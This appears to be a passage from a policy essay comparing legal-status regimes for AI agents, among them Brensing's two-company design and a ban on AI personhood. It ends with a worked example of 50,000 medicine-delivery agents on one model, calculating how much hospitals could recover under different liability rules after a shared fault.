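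*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a more limited form of personhood using two ordinary companies. An AI system runs an operating company, which can own assets and make contracts. A human-controlled holding company owns the operating company, acts as its director, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. The operating company must publish quarterly reports and undergo annual audits, and a crime or serious security breach would immediately suspend the AI's control. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

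The holding company is supposed to be ultimately liable for the operating company. But Brensing also responds to liability concerns by citing courts' power to pierce the corporate veil, which would hardly be necessary if the holding company always had to pay. A written guarantee from the holding company would make the design much stronger. The design also doesn't limit how many operating companies one holding company can have, or how many holding companies one person can control.

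Under one clause, half of each operating company's net profit would go to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance and the possible recognition of artificial entities. One such company would be a small campaign group, but ten thousand successful ones would form a well-funded lobby for expanding AI rights, which is close to the process Hoel and Aguirre fear.

### The case for no AI status

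Barring AI systems from personhood is the simplest proposal. It would stop entitlements from multiplying, spare officials from deciding when a copy becomes a separate holder, and keep attention on the people and companies that profit from the systems. Brensing reports that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argue AI personhood would mainly shield companies from liability, and that LoPucki argues companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility, commit crimes and weaken democratic control.

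The law can do a lot without AI personhood. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies existing agency law and the economic theory of how to supervise someone who acts for you. According to Brensing, Kolt would require developers, operators and users to keep a responsible human identifiable throughout. Brensing objects that naming a human achieves little once no human is making the decisions. But employers answer for employees whose decisions they never see, and making owners pay gives them a reason to choose safer agents.

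Ownerless agents are the best argument against a ban, but the precedent of ships supports that argument less than it seems to. A court can arrest a ship without letting it buy property or sue people. American courts already hear forfeiture cases brought against money and vehicles. A legislature could similarly let officials seize an abandoned agent's funds and switch the agent off without making it a legal person.

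Fortune (2026) published the argument that prohibition would fail because the technology and the people behind it will keep testing the limits of the law. That is a good reason not to ban AI-run business altogether, but a ban on AI personhood would leave such business legal. The weaknesses of a personhood ban are that it does nothing about ordinary shell companies or faults shared by many copies, and that it would wrong AI systems that came to have interests like ours. Shell companies and shared faults matter more at present, so a ban is a sensible starting point if other rules accompany it.

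| Proposal | Multiplied entitlements | Correlated behaviour | Split responsibility | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Limits them to property, contracts and lawsuits | Little effect | Helps within one A-corp, not across many | Form more A-corps |
| Identifiers and registers | Help officials count holders | Help if they name the model | Help victims find the owner | Run a model privately |
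| Adding up common control | Helps with limits on each owner | No effect | Strong | Hide control behind other people |
| Developer liability with capital | No effect | Strong | Strong for model defects | Use downloaded weights |
| Cap on AI legal persons | Strong | No effect | Partial | Use ordinary companies |
| Cap on running copies | Partial | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Copy secretly, or give each copy more work |
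| Duties above a threshold | Little effect | Strong if based on possible losses | Partial | Understate numbers or likeness |
| Unbundled personhood | Strong if votes and benefits are withheld | Little effect | May make it worse | Register where the bundle is widest |
| Brensing's two companies | Partial | No effect | Partial without a guarantee | Form more holding companies |
| No AI status | Strong | No effect | Leaves shell companies available | Use ordinary companies |

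### Fifty thousand agents and 200 companies

Suppose 200 companies each use 250 agents to arrange deliveries of refrigerated medicine to hospitals. All 50,000 agents run on one model. Each company has $2 million, and an agent's mistake spoils a load worth $40,000. One parent company owns 80 of the companies and has another $500 million. The other 120 have unrelated owners.

In an ordinary year, 500 agents make separate mistakes that cost $20 million in total. In a disastrous year, a faulty update makes every agent misread the temperature limits on the same day, and the loss is $2 billion, or $10 million per company. These are the amounts the hospitals would be unable to recover:

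| Rule | After 500 separate mistakes | After one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| No AI status; the companies are liable | None | $1.6 billion |
| One A-corp for each company | None | $1.6 billion |
| Each agent is a legal person with $8,000 | $16 million | $1.6 billion |
| Liability added up, including the parent's money | None | $1.1 billion |
| Cap of 10,000 agents, or 50 per company | None | None |
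| Liability added up, and the developer holds $1.1 billion | None | None |

Making each agent a person would do the most harm in an ordinary year, because it would split up money that could otherwise pay for any agent's mistakes. It would make no difference after the shared fault, when everyone's money would run out anyway. It could also have a large effect on politics. If the law treated the agents as individuals and they had enough money, they could together give one candidate $175 million per election under the $3,500 limit on donations. Withholding the right to donate would prevent this without affecting the deliveries.

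Extra duties would apply above 10,000 agents. The companies have $400 million between them, which would cover a shared fault in 10,000 agents at $40,000 per mistake if the agents were spread evenly among the companies. A hard cap at that number would protect the hospitals but remove four-fifths of the agents. Alternatively, the developer could hold $40,000 for each agent above the threshold, or $1.6 billion in all. Adding up liability would reduce this to $1.1 billion, because the hospitals could also claim the parent's $500 million.

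Keeping that $1.1 billion available would cost $22 million a year, or $440 per agent, if investors wanted 2% a year. If the chance of the shared fault was 0.1% a year, the capital would cover an average loss of only $1.1 million a year. A regulator could therefore accept less capital from a developer that released each update to at most 10,000 agents, spread evenly among the companies, and waited to see whether the deliveries arrived cold. The companies could then pay for a fault that appeared during the trial. The developer would still need some capital because the trial could miss a fault that stayed hidden until a heatwave.

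The companies might prefer to divide the agents among five models, with 10,000 on each. This might not solve the problem, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. A regulator could test all five on the same hidden delivery problems and treat models that failed on the same ones as a single model.

No single body has all the information needed to apply the threshold. The developer can count the agents running on its own servers and report the highest number each month. The company registry can identify the parent behind the 80 companies. A regulator would combine these records, estimate the loss per mistake from past deliveries, and repeat the tests after each major update. If a company ran downloaded weights on its own machines, the developer's count would not include its agents. The hospitals could help identify some of these agents by refusing deliveries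 from any company that had not registered its model and number of agents. If the law made hospitals bear the loss when they failed to check, they would have a strong reason to do so.
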